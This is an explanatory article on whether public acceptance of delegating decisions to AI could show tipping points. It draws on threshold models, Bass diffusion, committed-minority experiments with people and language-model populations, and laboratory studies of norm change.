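# Tipping points in public acceptance of delegating decisions to AI

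## What a tipping point in acceptance would be

Public acceptance of AI decision-making is the degree to which people approve of, or at least tolerate, AI systems making decisions that other people used to make, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, who gets a loan, or when a car brakes. Acceptance can change gradually as individuals try the systems and form their own opinions. In principle, it can also change abruptly when people watch one another before committing themselves. Acceptance may then stay low for years, even though many people would go along if others did, before rising within months. High acceptance can collapse in the same way once enough people have withdrawn theirs for the rest to follow.

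A tipping point, in the strict sense that comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, is a level of adoption above which adoption keeps rising without any further push until the population reaches a different state. If a small push leaves adoption below that level, it drifts back to where it was. In everyday speech, the term means any moment when change becomes fast. Whether acceptance of AI has a tipping point in the strict sense depends on how strongly people respond to one another, which researchers can measure, and on what exactly people are adopting.

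### Use, acceptance, delegation and deference

A man who describes an odd rash to a chatbot has used AI but not yet delegated a decision to it. If the chatbot answers that the rash is harmless and he cancels his doctor's appointment without looking further, he has delegated, because the system's output settled a consequential decision with little or no independent checking. If he instead keeps the appointment, hears that he needs a biopsy, and refuses it because the AI judged otherwise, he is deferring, which means following an AI's judgement over his own or another person's because it comes from the AI. Acceptance means approving of delegation, or not objecting to it, whether or not one practises it. For example, the man's neighbour may never have opened a chatbot but see nothing wrong with a clinic letting software decide which patients to see first.

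People can do any of these without the others. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer and signs whatever contract a chatbot drafted has delegated, though he might trust a lawyer more. An office worker may use AI for hours to polish emails and still oppose its use in hiring. Institutions also delegate on behalf of people who had no say. When a bank hands its loan decisions to an algorithm, the applicants can only accept that choice or object to it.

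This definition of delegation follows Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), who set out a research programme on the subject in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. They use the term only for cases in which an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing enters a consequential decision with limited verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation by the user. Asking a chatbot for background information does not count as delegation, but acting on its answer may.

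They do not think the evidence yet establishes widespread delegation in the strong sense. Growing numbers of people consult AI about health, law, money and personal troubles, but most of the studies reviewed record intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and do not observe anyone relying on AI in a decision with consequences. To find strong delegation, they would check whether people follow an AI recommendation that conflicts with their prior view or with an expert's advice, and whether users search less and ask for fewer second opinions as they keep using the system. A count of users measures neither of these, and is even less informative about whether the wider public would tolerate delegation by banks, schools or courts.

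Below, "adoption" can mean delegating decisions to AI or openly approving of such delegation, as long as a person either does it or does not.

### A crowd of one hundred

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives a widely used account of how abrupt collective change can happen. It models choices between two options where the costs and benefits of each depend on how many other people choose it. A person's threshold is the share of other people who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the costs. Granovetter's main example is a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also meant the model to cover strikes, voting, the adoption of contraception in Korean villages and walking out of a boring lecture.

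A person's threshold describes how they behave, which may not match what they believe. Granovetter cited interviews with delinquent boys who mostly did not think it right to break the law, but joined in because they would have lost standing by refusing. Similarly, a doctor who privately thinks a diagnostic system is better than she is may still have a high threshold for relying on it, because a mistake would hurt her reputation more if she alone relied on the system than if the whole profession did.

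In Granovetter's example, 100 people are milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody follows the instigator, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

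So it is risky to infer people's attitudes from how many of them delegate decisions. Hardly anyone in a country might let software decide even though most people there aren't sceptical, or nearly everyone might do so without much enthusiasm.

Granovetter also showed how easily the chain breaks. He imagined a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds, from which crowds of 100 gather at random. In 37% of the crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. In another 14%, one person starts to riot but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins in. Just over half the crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, although all of them come from the same population.

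Part of this fragility comes from assuming that people respond to their thresholds deterministically. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with simulated people who can drop out as well as join, and whose probability of acting rises smoothly around the threshold instead of jumping from 0 to 1. In the milder of their two main noise settings, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter joins with probability 0.45 in each period, so a gap in the thresholds seldom holds up the cascade for long. The unpredictability that Granovetter had found largely disappeared. Noise could also start cascades in groups with too few instigators, and these effects grew with the size of the group. Because national populations are very large, whether one comes to accept AI delegation is unlikely to depend on a single person's threshold, though it may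 well depend on the overall shape of the distribution.

### Resting points

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below x. If a share r of the population has adopted in this period, everyone with a threshold at or below r adopts in the next, which gives the rule

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

Adoption stops changing where F(r) = r, because at that level as many people are willing to adopt as have already adopted. On a graph with this period's adoption on the horizontal axis and next period's on the vertical axis, these points lie where the curve of F meets the diagonal. Adoption grows where the curve is above the diagonal and, if people choose afresh each period, shrinks where the curve is below it.

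*Threshold Models* (2009), a chapter of course notes, gives an example in which thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 60%. In that range F(x) = 2(x − 0.1), and the resting points are 0%, 20% and 100%. Adoption that starts at 25% rises to 30%, 40%, 60% and then 100%, while adoption that starts at 15% falls to 10% and then to zero. The resting point at 20% is the tipping point in the strict sense. It is unstable, which means that a population at exactly 20% would stay there, but the slightest disturbance would send adoption up or down.

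Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He fixed the average threshold at 25% and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds scatter around the average. With a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, adoption that starts from nothing climbs to about 4% and stops. As the scatter widens, the final level rises slowly to about 6%, then jumps to nearly 100% at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. The average person is no keener than before, but the wider scatter adds a few more people with very low thresholds, enough for adoption to reach the thresholds of the many people near the average.

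The rule above gives the full picture for three values of the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation (average threshold 25%) | Low resting level | Tipping point | High resting level | Committed minority that removes the low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 14.4% | nearly 100% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 8.6% | nearly 100% | 0.4% |
| 13 | none | none | nearly 100% | none needed |

With a standard deviation of 12, if a campaign lifts adoption from 4% to 8% and then stops, adoption slides back, because F(8%) is only 7.8%. If it lifts adoption to 9%, everyone eventually adopts. A committed minority, meaning people who keep to the new behaviour whatever others do, raises the low resting level itself, because its members never slide back. If people chosen at random commit for good, 0.4% of the population is enough to make the low resting level and the tipping point meet and disappear.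 With a standard deviation of 10, it takes 3.7%. The critical mass, the smallest group able to push a population past its tipping point, therefore depends on the distribution of thresholds. A figure from one setting, such as the well-known 25% from a laboratory study of naming conventions, may not apply to another.

In the bottom row of the table, where the standard deviation is 13, adoption does not cross a tipping point, because there is no low level at which it would settle. If it were reset to zero in the seventh period, it would climb again by itself. Adoption still starts slowly, reaching only 12% after seven periods, and then rises to 16%, 23%, 45%, 94% and nearly 100%. On a graph, this looks like a typical tipping point, with a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

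### The response slope

A resting point, where F meets the diagonal, is stable if the slope of F there is less than 1 and unstable if it is greater. If adoption rises one percentage point above a resting point where the slope is 0.7, it will be about 0.7 points above in the next period, then 0.49, and the disturbance dies out. With a slope of 1.3, the gap widens to about 1.3 points, then 1.69, and keeps growing. In the example with a standard deviation of 12, the slope is 0.72 at the low resting level and 1.31 at the tipping point.

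Outside the model, this quantity is the response slope, which is how many percentage points a person's chance of adopting rises for each percentage point of adoption they see in others. An experimenter can measure it by showing people different levels of adoption and recording what they do. A tipping point requires a response slope above 1 at some level of adoption, so these measurements can help show whether one is possible.

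Just below a tipping point adoption falls back, so F(x) is smaller than x. Just above it adoption grows, so F(x) is larger than x. F therefore rises by more than x does between those two levels, and if F is smooth, its slope must exceed 1 somewhere between them. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, F(x) − x falls as x grows and can equal zero only once. The population then has a single resting point and returns to it from any starting level.

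Imitation can still magnify change in such a population. With a constant response slope s, an outside push of one point moves adoption by 1/(1 − s) points, which is two points if the slope is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. The course notes give an example in which a quarter of a group will participate regardless of others, an eighth never will, and the rest have evenly spread thresholds. The slope is then 0.625 and the resting level is two thirds. Expelling the eighth who never participate raises participation to 100% of the remaining group. Removing them from the count raises the rate to 76%, and imitation accounts for the rest. The slope in the smaller group is still only 0.71, so participation rises from two thirds to 100% without a tipping point.

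The rule works in only one direction. With normal thresholds and a standard deviation of 13, the slope of F reaches about 3 near the average threshold, but there is still only one resting point because the curve never drops below the diagonal on the way up. A shallow slope over part of the range doesn't rule out a tipping point either. An experiment that compares responses at 50% and 90% adoption could miss a steep stretch between 10% and 30%.

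A person's decision to join also depends on which other people they see. Granovetter gave the example of someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 have joined. If he knows no one there, he holds back. If he knows 20 of them, 15 of those have joined, and friends weigh twice as much as strangers, he perceives a participation rate of 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. National adoption figures may therefore be a poor guide to the adoption rates people respond to.

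Granovetter noted that change stalls when people hide what they do, because many people's thresholds may already have been passed without their knowing it. Delegating to AI is easy to hide. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe people's dealings with chatbots as largely private and unobserved. Approval can stay hidden too. *Modelling social norms*, a review of mathematical models by Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), separates beliefs about what others do from beliefs about what others think one should do. People can be wrong about either, and a norm that few privately support can persist because of that mistake. The models reviewed also include people who resist pressure and turn against a behaviour because others promote it, and each such person lowers the average response slope.

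### Why undoing a shift can be harder than causing it

A population with two stable adoption levels shows hysteresis, meaning that reversing a shift takes a larger push than causing it did. The average threshold might fall while the standard deviation stays at 12, for example because AI systems become more reliable and people need less reassurance from others. At an average threshold of 25%, adoption stays at 4%. Once the average falls just below 24.7%, the low stable level disappears and adoption rises to nearly 100%.

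If the systems then deteriorate and the average threshold returns to 25%, adoption stays high, because people see almost everyone else adopting, which is far more reassurance than most of them need. Adoption falls from about 94% to almost zero only when the average threshold passes 75.3%. Reversing the rise therefore takes a change of about fifty percentage points in the average threshold, although a third of a point was enough to cause it.

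The collapse in this example is as abrupt as the rise. Granovetter described a "reverse bandwagon", in which some participants drop out, participation falls below other people's thresholds, and those people drop out too. If acceptance of AI works this way, a public that had long delegated decisions to it could go through a string of failures with no visible loss of acceptance and then abandon the practice all at once.

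Adoption of real behaviours seldom ends at 0% or 100%. In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping*, Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the model to allow for this. They divided the population into people who will certainly act (share a), people who never will, and people whose action depends on others (share c). The rule becomes r(t + 1) = a + c·F(r(t)), and adoption settles between a and a + c. They then derived F from a network in which each person looks only at their own contacts.

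The model has a tipping point only under certain conditions. In one case, people who are open to the behaviour adopt it once 40% of their contacts have. With 67% of the population open to it, adoption jumped as the share of people certain to adopt grew, and it stayed high when that share shrank again. With 58% open to it, adoption rose and fell smoothly, without hysteresis. If AI delegation behaves like this, the number of people who rule it out on principle can determine whether there is a tipping point, as well as limiting the final level of adoption.

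### A steep curve with no tipping point

Marketing researchers have their own standard model of how new products spread, which Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey it and its many descendants. Let F now stand for the share of people who have adopted by time t, no longer for the distribution of thresholds. The Bass model is then

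dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF).

The factor 1 − F is the share of people who have not yet adopted. Each of them adopts at a rate p + qF. The coefficient p is the constant part of that rate, which does not depend on other people, and q measures how much word of mouth or social pressure raises the rate as more people adopt.

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) combined 213 applications from 15 articles. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) reports the meta-analysis's main result as p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With time in years, these values produce a pronounced S-curve in which adoption reaches 15% after three years, 44% after six, 74% after nine and 91% after twelve.

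Adoption grows fastest at (ln q − ln p)/(p + q), which is 6.2 years. Setting the derivative of (1 − F)(p + qF) with respect to F to zero gives the level of adoption at that moment, (q − p)/(2q), or 46%. Adoption is then growing by 11 percentage points a year, and imitation accounts for about 85% of that growth.

The curve is steep, mostly because people copy one another, but it has no tipping point. The right-hand side of the equation is positive at every level of adoption below 100%, so adoption always grows and there is no level below which it would fall back. If adoption dropped from 40% to 5%, it would start climbing again at once. Setting q to zero removes imitation, but everyone still adopts eventually, only more slowly.

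Letting people give the product up does not change this. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the model in which adopters can stop. If 10% of adopters quit each year, adoption grows at 0% and shrinks at 100%, and because the growth equation is quadratic, growth can cross zero only once in between. With the same p and q, that happens at 76%, and adoption settles there from any starting level. The Bass model has no range in which adopters are too few to sustain the behaviour, because each additional adopter adds the same amount, q, to everyone else's rate of adopting. The q of 0.38 is a yearly rate among people who have not adopted, so it cannot be used as the response slope.

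A fast rise in the use of AI is therefore equally consistent with a tipping point and with none. Historical sales curves do little to show which is more common. In *The Bass Model*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) point out that most past data describe innovations that succeeded, and that little is known about the sales of those that failed. The missing data matter because a product that stalled at 4% because too few other people used it would be evidence of a tipping point.

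When the model is fitted to a rise still in progress, its estimates shift as data accumulate. Albers cites work showing that when further periods of observation raise the last recorded number of adopters by 10%, the estimate of q falls by about 10% on average and that of p rises by about 15%. Fitting the curve early therefore tends to overstate imitation.

### Umbrellas in the rain

Both models assume that people respond to one another, but sometimes people are responding to the same thing. Granovetter borrowed the sociologist Max Weber's example of people along a street who all put up their umbrellas at once when a shower begins. This would look like a cascade, but each person is reacting to the rain. Granovetter allowed that a few people may open theirs partly because others have. His model loses its interest, he wrote, when all or most thresholds are at 0% or 100%, because almost nobody's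 behaviour then depends on anyone else's.

A better product or a new law can change many people's behaviour at once without anyone copying anyone else. Suppose 20% of people let software file their taxes and 80% refuse, whatever others do. A new version then fixes the errors that had put off half of the refusers, and adoption rises from 20% to 60% in one season. If the errors came back, adoption would return to 20%, so there is no hysteresis. Gavrilets and colleagues list outside causes that can move norms in this way, including new information about costs and benefits, economic change, and policies that reward or regulate behaviour.

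An outside cause and a tipping point can also work together. In the example with a standard deviation of 12, better systems lowered the average threshold by a third of a point, and imitation produced the rest of the rise in adoption. A population that has tipped stays at its new level after the outside cause goes away, unlike people with umbrellas, who close them when the rain stops. Very different levels of adoption in places with the same technology and laws would also point to a tipping point, because a common cause alone should bring them to similar levels. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that hold the system fixed and vary only what people learn about other people's choices.

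Records of who adopted when are harder to use. A researcher can infer each person's threshold from the number of people who adopted before them, but Granovetter conceded that this is circular, because the thresholds will reproduce the adoption history even if everyone was responding to an outside event, such as rain, and not to each other. The remedy is to predict thresholds from people's characteristics in one place and test the predictions in another. Granovetter reported that David Dozier used data from 18 Korean villages to try to predict the spread of family planning in five others. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained less than half the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions close to perfect. Granovetter still urged caution, because some of the characteristics could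 not have been measured before the women made their choices.

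## The naming experiment and the 25% minority

The 25% figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which reports an experiment where people tried to agree on a name for a face. The researchers wanted to know how many people must keep to a new behaviour before everyone else abandons the old one. Earlier estimates ranged from 10%, in computer simulations, to nearly 40%, in observational work on gender conventions. A proper test has to vary the size of the minority while holding the rest of the setting fixed, which observation alone cannot do.

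### Ten groups and one face

The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed everyone the same picture of a man or a woman. Both partners typed a name for the person. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. They then saw what their partner had typed, but never learned who the partner was.

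The game did not reward agreement across the whole group, yet every group soon settled on a single name. When at most two players still used other names, confederates of the researchers began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the game ended. The other players could not tell them from ordinary participants. The confederates formed a committed minority whose size, as a share of the group, varied between groups.

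In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and all five minorities failed, including the largest, at 21%. Some players tried the new name but went back to the old one, and in the final round an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name. In the other five groups, the minority was 25% or larger, and most of the ordinary players adopted the new name every time. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them adopted it, and with a minority of 31%, all of them did. In one matched pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

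This looks like a tipping point in the strict sense, since the new name spread only when the minority promoting it was above a certain size. The experiment locates that threshold only roughly, because it had ten groups, none with a minority between 21% and 25%, and the trials averaged about 45 rounds. For groups this small and games this short, the researchers' simulations put the critical mass between 20% and 30%. The confederates also kept using the new name until the end, so the experiment did not test whether it would have survived without them, as hysteresis would predict.

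### The last twelve encounters

Centola and colleagues explain the result with a simple decision rule. Each player remembers the names that partners used in the last M encounters and types whichever was most common, because it is the most likely to produce a match. At the start, everyone's memory contains only the old name.

In a very large group, this rule takes the same form as the threshold model with a committed minority. Let r be the share of encounters in which a partner uses the new name, C the committed share of the group, and G(r) the probability that the new name is the more common one in a memory of M encounters. Adoption then settles where

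r = C + (1 − C)·G(r).

Without a committed minority (C = 0), the tipping point is 50%, because the two names are equally good and players follow the majority. As in the threshold model, a large enough committed minority removes the low resting level. With M = 12, this happens when C reaches 24.2%. Just below that value, the new name turns up in about 32% of encounters, although only a tenth of the uncommitted players are using it.

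The 25% therefore refers to people who never give up the new name. If a quarter of the players tried the new name for a few rounds and then chose freely, the group would return to the old one. The share of survey respondents who say they let AI decide things cannot simply be compared with 25%, because most of them may be ready to stop.

Longer memories raise the critical mass because a run of chance encounters is less likely to mislead players. If one encounter in four brings the new name, that name will be the more common one in 16% of memories that hold four encounters, but in only 3% of those that hold twelve, counting ties as half. Players with short memories therefore often switch by chance, and then pass the new name on. In simulations reported in their supplement, Centola and colleagues found a critical mass of just over 10% at M = 4 and 40% at M = 100. *Opinion response functions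 are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) later reported a simulated critical mass of about 31% at M = 25. As memory grows without limit, the critical mass approaches one half.

The value of 12 for M came from an earlier experiment on the same website. The model correctly predicted about 80% of players' choices with memories longer than about ten encounters, so individual behaviour sets only a lower bound on M. The group outcomes narrow the range, since a critical mass between 21% and 25% implies an M between about 9 and 13. With M at 12, the main paper predicts a critical mass approaching 24.3% in large populations, and the supplement puts it at 24.2% for populations of 1,000 to 100,000. Population size hardly affects the critical mass in this model, but changing the memory length can more than triple it.

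Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be a universal value. The payments in their experiment strongly favoured matching. People outside the laboratory may also be emotionally attached to what they already do, whereas participants had no such attachment to a name their group had settled on minutes earlier.

### Why other models give other numbers

The 10% estimate that the experiment failed to confirm comes from *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). In its model, a person can hold the old opinion, the new one or both. In each encounter, a speaker voices one of the opinions they hold. If the listener already holds it, both drop the other opinion, and if not, the listener adds it. Two encounters in a row with committed members are therefore enough to convert someone, however often they have heard the old opinion.

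In this model, a small minority can convert everyone else because people do not consider how common each opinion is. As the minority passes the critical value of 9.8%, the share of the population that still holds only the old opinion falls from about 65% to zero. A smaller minority also wins eventually in any finite population, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of people, whereas above the critical value it grows only logarithmically. Xie and colleagues recommend the model for cases in which people lose little by changing their minds or do so unconsciously. Players in the naming experiment, by contrast, lost money for every mismatch, and minorities well above 10% failed to win them over.

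People often meet in groups rather than pairs, as in a staff meeting or an email thread. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) extends the model to groups. One member says a name, and if all the others already know it, the group has a set probability of agreeing on it and forgetting the alternative. The researchers ran the model on records of who met whom in a French high school with 327 people. When the probability was about one third, one committed person (0.3% of the school) overturned the established name in 95% of the runs. When the probability was 1, that person converted almost nobody.

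Reluctance to agree can help the minority. People who are slow to settle keep both names in mind, so the new one survives their conversations with the majority while the committed members keep repeating it. If people are too reluctant, both names persist. With a committed minority of 1% or 3%, meeting in groups of five instead of pairs narrowed the range of conditions in which the minority took over, while much larger groups widened it again. In a larger group, it is less likely that everyone already knows the new name, but each agreement converts more people at once.

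Time can matter more than the size of the minority. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated people who follow the majority of their neighbours, alongside a committed minority that moves from one neighbourhood to the next. In many configurations, the minority always won if the simulation ran for long enough. Longer memories slowed the change, and more movement sped it up.

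*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, a review of the wider literature by Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), finds that change typically sets in when about 25% of people take part, with a range from 10% to 43%, and that it may not happen at all if people are resistant. The models above show that the critical mass depends on how much evidence people want before they switch, how much they lose from a mismatch, and whom they meet.

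### Language models in the same game

Several recent experiments replaced the human players with language models, which allows much larger populations and far more repetitions, although the models may not respond to one another as people would. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used groups of 24 or 48 copies of the same model. Each copy received a record of its last few encounters, chose between two letters, and gained points for matching its partner's choice.

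The critical mass ranged from 2%, with a version of Meta's Llama 3, to 67%, with the older Llama 2, and depended heavily on which letter the group was already using. Each population leaned towards one of the two letters, even when single copies with empty memories had shown no preference. A small minority could lead a group to the favoured letter but not away from it. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter even with no committed members.

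Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass for every pairing within several sets of words. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% was enough to replace one word for an emotion with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For some pairs, no committed group of any size could cause the change. They concluded that critical mass is a property of the pair of competing conventions rather than of the population. In small populations it also depended on the number of members, and it settled at a fixed value only as the population grew.

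The position of the committed members matters too. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents. Each agent followed the responses that one of four language models had given to every possible memory in an earlier study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). On the network with the most unequally distributed connections, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected ones. Populations in which everyone could meet everyone, as in the human experiment, were usually harder to tip than networks. Limiting each person to ten contacts also lowers the critical mass in the human-based model of Centola and colleagues,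 but the effect is much smaller and the critical mass stays above 20%.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which mixed groups of people and language models repeatedly described things to one another. The groups did not change steadily as the share of models rose, so automated accounts that push a view may not count towards a critical mass as committed people do.

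### When a choice pays off by itself

In the naming game, players benefit from a choice only if their partner makes the same one. Much delegation to AI has benefits and risks that do not depend on what other people choose. For example, a man who asks a chatbot about his rash saves himself an appointment whether or not his neighbours do the same, and their habits will not protect him if the answer is wrong.

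In the experiment, a match was worth 20 cents more than a mismatch. Suppose typing the new name also earned a private bonus, whatever the partner typed, and let v be the bonus as a fraction of those 20 cents. Under the decision rule, a player would then switch once the new name made up more than (1 − v)/2 of remembered encounters. This threshold is half with no bonus and a quarter with a bonus of 10 cents. With a bonus of more than 20 cents, a player would switch even if nobody else did.

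For a large population with a memory of twelve encounters, the rule gives these approximate values:

| What the new name offers | Critical mass that brings it in | Critical mass that restores the old name |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the old name | 24% | 24% |
| Twice the reward for a match | 10% | 43% |
| A private bonus worth half as much as matching | 4% | 53% |
| A private bonus worth more than matching | none needed | no share is enough |

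The second row corresponds to a variant in the supplement, where Centola and colleagues found a critical mass of less than 10% when players preferred the new name twice as much as the established one. They describe the increase in critical mass as marginal when players prefer the established name, but the rule implies a rise from 24% to about 43% when players prefer it twice as much.

If delegation has a moderate private benefit, very few committed users can spread it, but pushing it out again takes more than half the population. If the systems start to make harmful mistakes and delegating leaves users worse off, the reverse is true, and a few committed refusers could end a practice that nearly everyone follows. The bottom row has no tipping point because people respond only to their own payoff, as they do when they open umbrellas in the rain.

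Some evidence suggests that people can benefit individually from delegating. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu et al. (2026) gave people in a negotiation experiment an AI that could advise them, coach them or negotiate for them. Those who let it negotiate tended to do better, though the estimated gain was only suggestive, and their counterparts also benefited. The researchers attribute people's reluctance to delegate to the discomfort of giving up control rather than to a lack of personal gain. Such discomfort is a personal deterrent, and it need not lessen when other people start delegating.

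Hila (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by argument in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*. The paper treats the choice between delegating freely and checking AI output as a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by choosing one option whatever others do, although everyone would be better off if all chose the other. Unchecked delegation saves the individual effort, while the harm from undetected errors falls largely on everyone else. If these payoffs are right, a population drifts towards delegation from any starting point without needing a critical mass, even though the outcome may be bad for everyone.

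### Where delegation does resemble the naming game

Some delegation works only if colleagues delegate too. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) gives the example of software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Each doctor who uses it saves time, so doctors can adopt it one by one. Using that time to see more patients is harder, because the booking system, the administrative staff and the other doctors would also have to change. A doctor who reorganises alone bears the disruption but gets little of the benefit.

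Ercole's model therefore has two stable states. In one, every doctor uses the tool for personal convenience, and in the other, all have reorganised their work around it. The tipping point between them is the share of doctors at which each doctor's benefit from a reorganised clinic just offsets the extra burden of taking part and the loss of the private benefit. Tools whose benefits are mostly private have only one stable state and spread without coordination. The same reasoning applies to triage and referrals, which, unlike writing notes, involve consequential decisions. Software could decide which patients a clinic sees first, and all the staff would have to work from its list.

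The model also contains a form of hysteresis. Once enough doctors have reorganised, new routines form and permanently reduce the effort of working the new way, so a clinic that slips back can try again more easily. But if managers break a promise to share the gains, doctors' trust may fall faster than the effort does, and repeated attempts then make matters worse. The model shows that a tipping point is possible in medicine, but Ercole has not fitted it to data from any hospital, so it can't be used to locate one.

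Professional standards and liability create a similar dependence, because courts often judge a professional's conduct partly by what competent colleagues would have done. A doctor who follows a diagnostic system's mistaken advice when few others use it therefore risks a lawsuit as well as her reputation. Once nearly all her colleagues rely on the system, a doctor who wrongly overrules it is the one who has to explain herself. Doctors are safer doing what their colleagues do, and the naming game rewards the same behavior. This pressure could lead a profession to abandon a system as well as to adopt it.

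Coworkers also have to match one another in how openly they use AI. Hila models the norms of a small team as a coordination game. Members can either disclose their use of AI and record where its claims come from, or keep quiet and work fast. Each member does best by following the same norm as the rest. Both norms are stable, although the team would be better off with disclosure. A small team can choose between them by talking about it, which players in the naming experiment could not do.

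Competition at work can also lead careful people to delegate. As more colleagues hand in quick, unchecked AI work, those who still check everything fall behind, so the pressure to stop checking grows with the number who have stopped. Hila calls the resulting state delegation lock-in. It may not last, because errors accumulate and people lose the skill to catch them.

Other people may have more influence on whether someone approves of delegating decisions to AI than on whether he does it. A teacher can let software mark essays without telling anyone, but if he says in the staff room that it should mark the final exam, his colleagues may judge him for it. In Shymanski and colleagues' terms, this makes approval a social norm, which people enforce through disapproval or punishment, rather than a convention like a name. The critical mass then also depends on how heavily people penalise those who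 depart from the norm, whereas the penalty in the naming game was always 10 cents.

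## The experiment on norms that outlive their support

Disapproval can keep a norm going after most people have stopped wanting it. If people who break the norm alone face disapproval, everyone may wait for others to go first. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, recreated this situation in a laboratory to find out when groups escape it. Unlike in the naming experiment, where the researchers' confederates pushed for the new name, participants here had to push for change themselves and pay for it out of their own earnings.

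### A majority that keeps growing

The experiment divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 societies, six with ten members and the rest with 20. In every round, the software paired the members at random and each chose blue or green. An earlier draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), gives the payoffs for the standard version. Players earned 30 points for choosing their preferred colour and 20 for the other. If two partners chose different colours, each lost 4 points for every member of the society who had chosen the opposite colour.

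Everyone preferred blue at first because the researchers had set the rewards that way. From the second round on, each player who still preferred blue had a 10% chance per round of changing to green for good. On average, 52% preferred green by round 8, 81% by round 17, and 96% by round 31, the last. The players knew about the 10% chance from the start, so late in the game nobody had reason to think that blue was still popular.

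By then, nearly everyone would have earned 30 points a round instead of 20 if the whole society had switched to green. But the first person to switch met a partner who had chosen blue, lost 4 points for each of the 19 others, and finished the round with −46 points. That was 66 points, or about two dollars, worse than choosing blue, while the partner lost only 4 points.

### Where the tipping point comes from

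Let f be the share of other players who choose green, b the extra reward for choosing one's preferred colour (10 points), and p the penalty for being the only one to deviate (76 points). A player who chooses green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − f and then loses p(1 − f), so the expected loss is p(1 − f)². For a player who chooses blue, it is pf². The difference is p(1 − 2f), so someone who prefers green does better by choosing it once

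f > 1/2 − b/(2p).

With the standard payoffs, blue and green earn the same on average when about 43% of the other players choose green. Andreoni and colleagues call this share the tipping threshold, and it is a tipping point in the strict sense. If eight of the other 19 players choose green, blue still earns two points more on average, but if nine do, green earns six points more. In one condition, they lowered the threshold to 30% by raising the reward for green from 30 points to 50. In another, they lowered it to just under 24%, which they label 23%, by cutting the penalty from 4 points per person to 1.

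Some players have to switch before the tipping point, while it still costs them money. In the model, they do so because they expect their example to hasten the change. Someone who thinks it will bring the change forward by γ rounds counts the benefit b not once but 1 + γ times, which gives a personal threshold of

1/2 − (1 + γ)b/(2p).

A player is willing to go first if this is zero or less, which requires γ to be at least p/b − 1. In their main prediction, Andreoni and colleagues assumed that γ follows a bell curve with an average of one round and a standard deviation of one round. When the tipping point is 30%, going first makes sense to anyone who expects to save at least 1.5 rounds, which is about 30% of people. At 35%, the required saving is 2.3 rounds, and 9% of people expect that much, or about two in a society of 20. At 40%, it is four rounds, which only one person in 700 expects.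 At 43%, it is 6.6 rounds, which practically nobody expects.

The number of people willing to start therefore falls to almost nothing over a narrow range of tipping points. The model predicts almost certain change when the tipping point is below about 35%, and almost no change when it is much higher. The 35% separates situations in which a society can reach its tipping point unaided from those in which it can't. It is not the share of the population that has to switch, so it does not conflict with the 25% from the naming experiment.

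### What the societies did

Every society settled on blue at the start. The counts below come from the 2020 working paper by Andreoni and colleagues.

| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Standard payoffs | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
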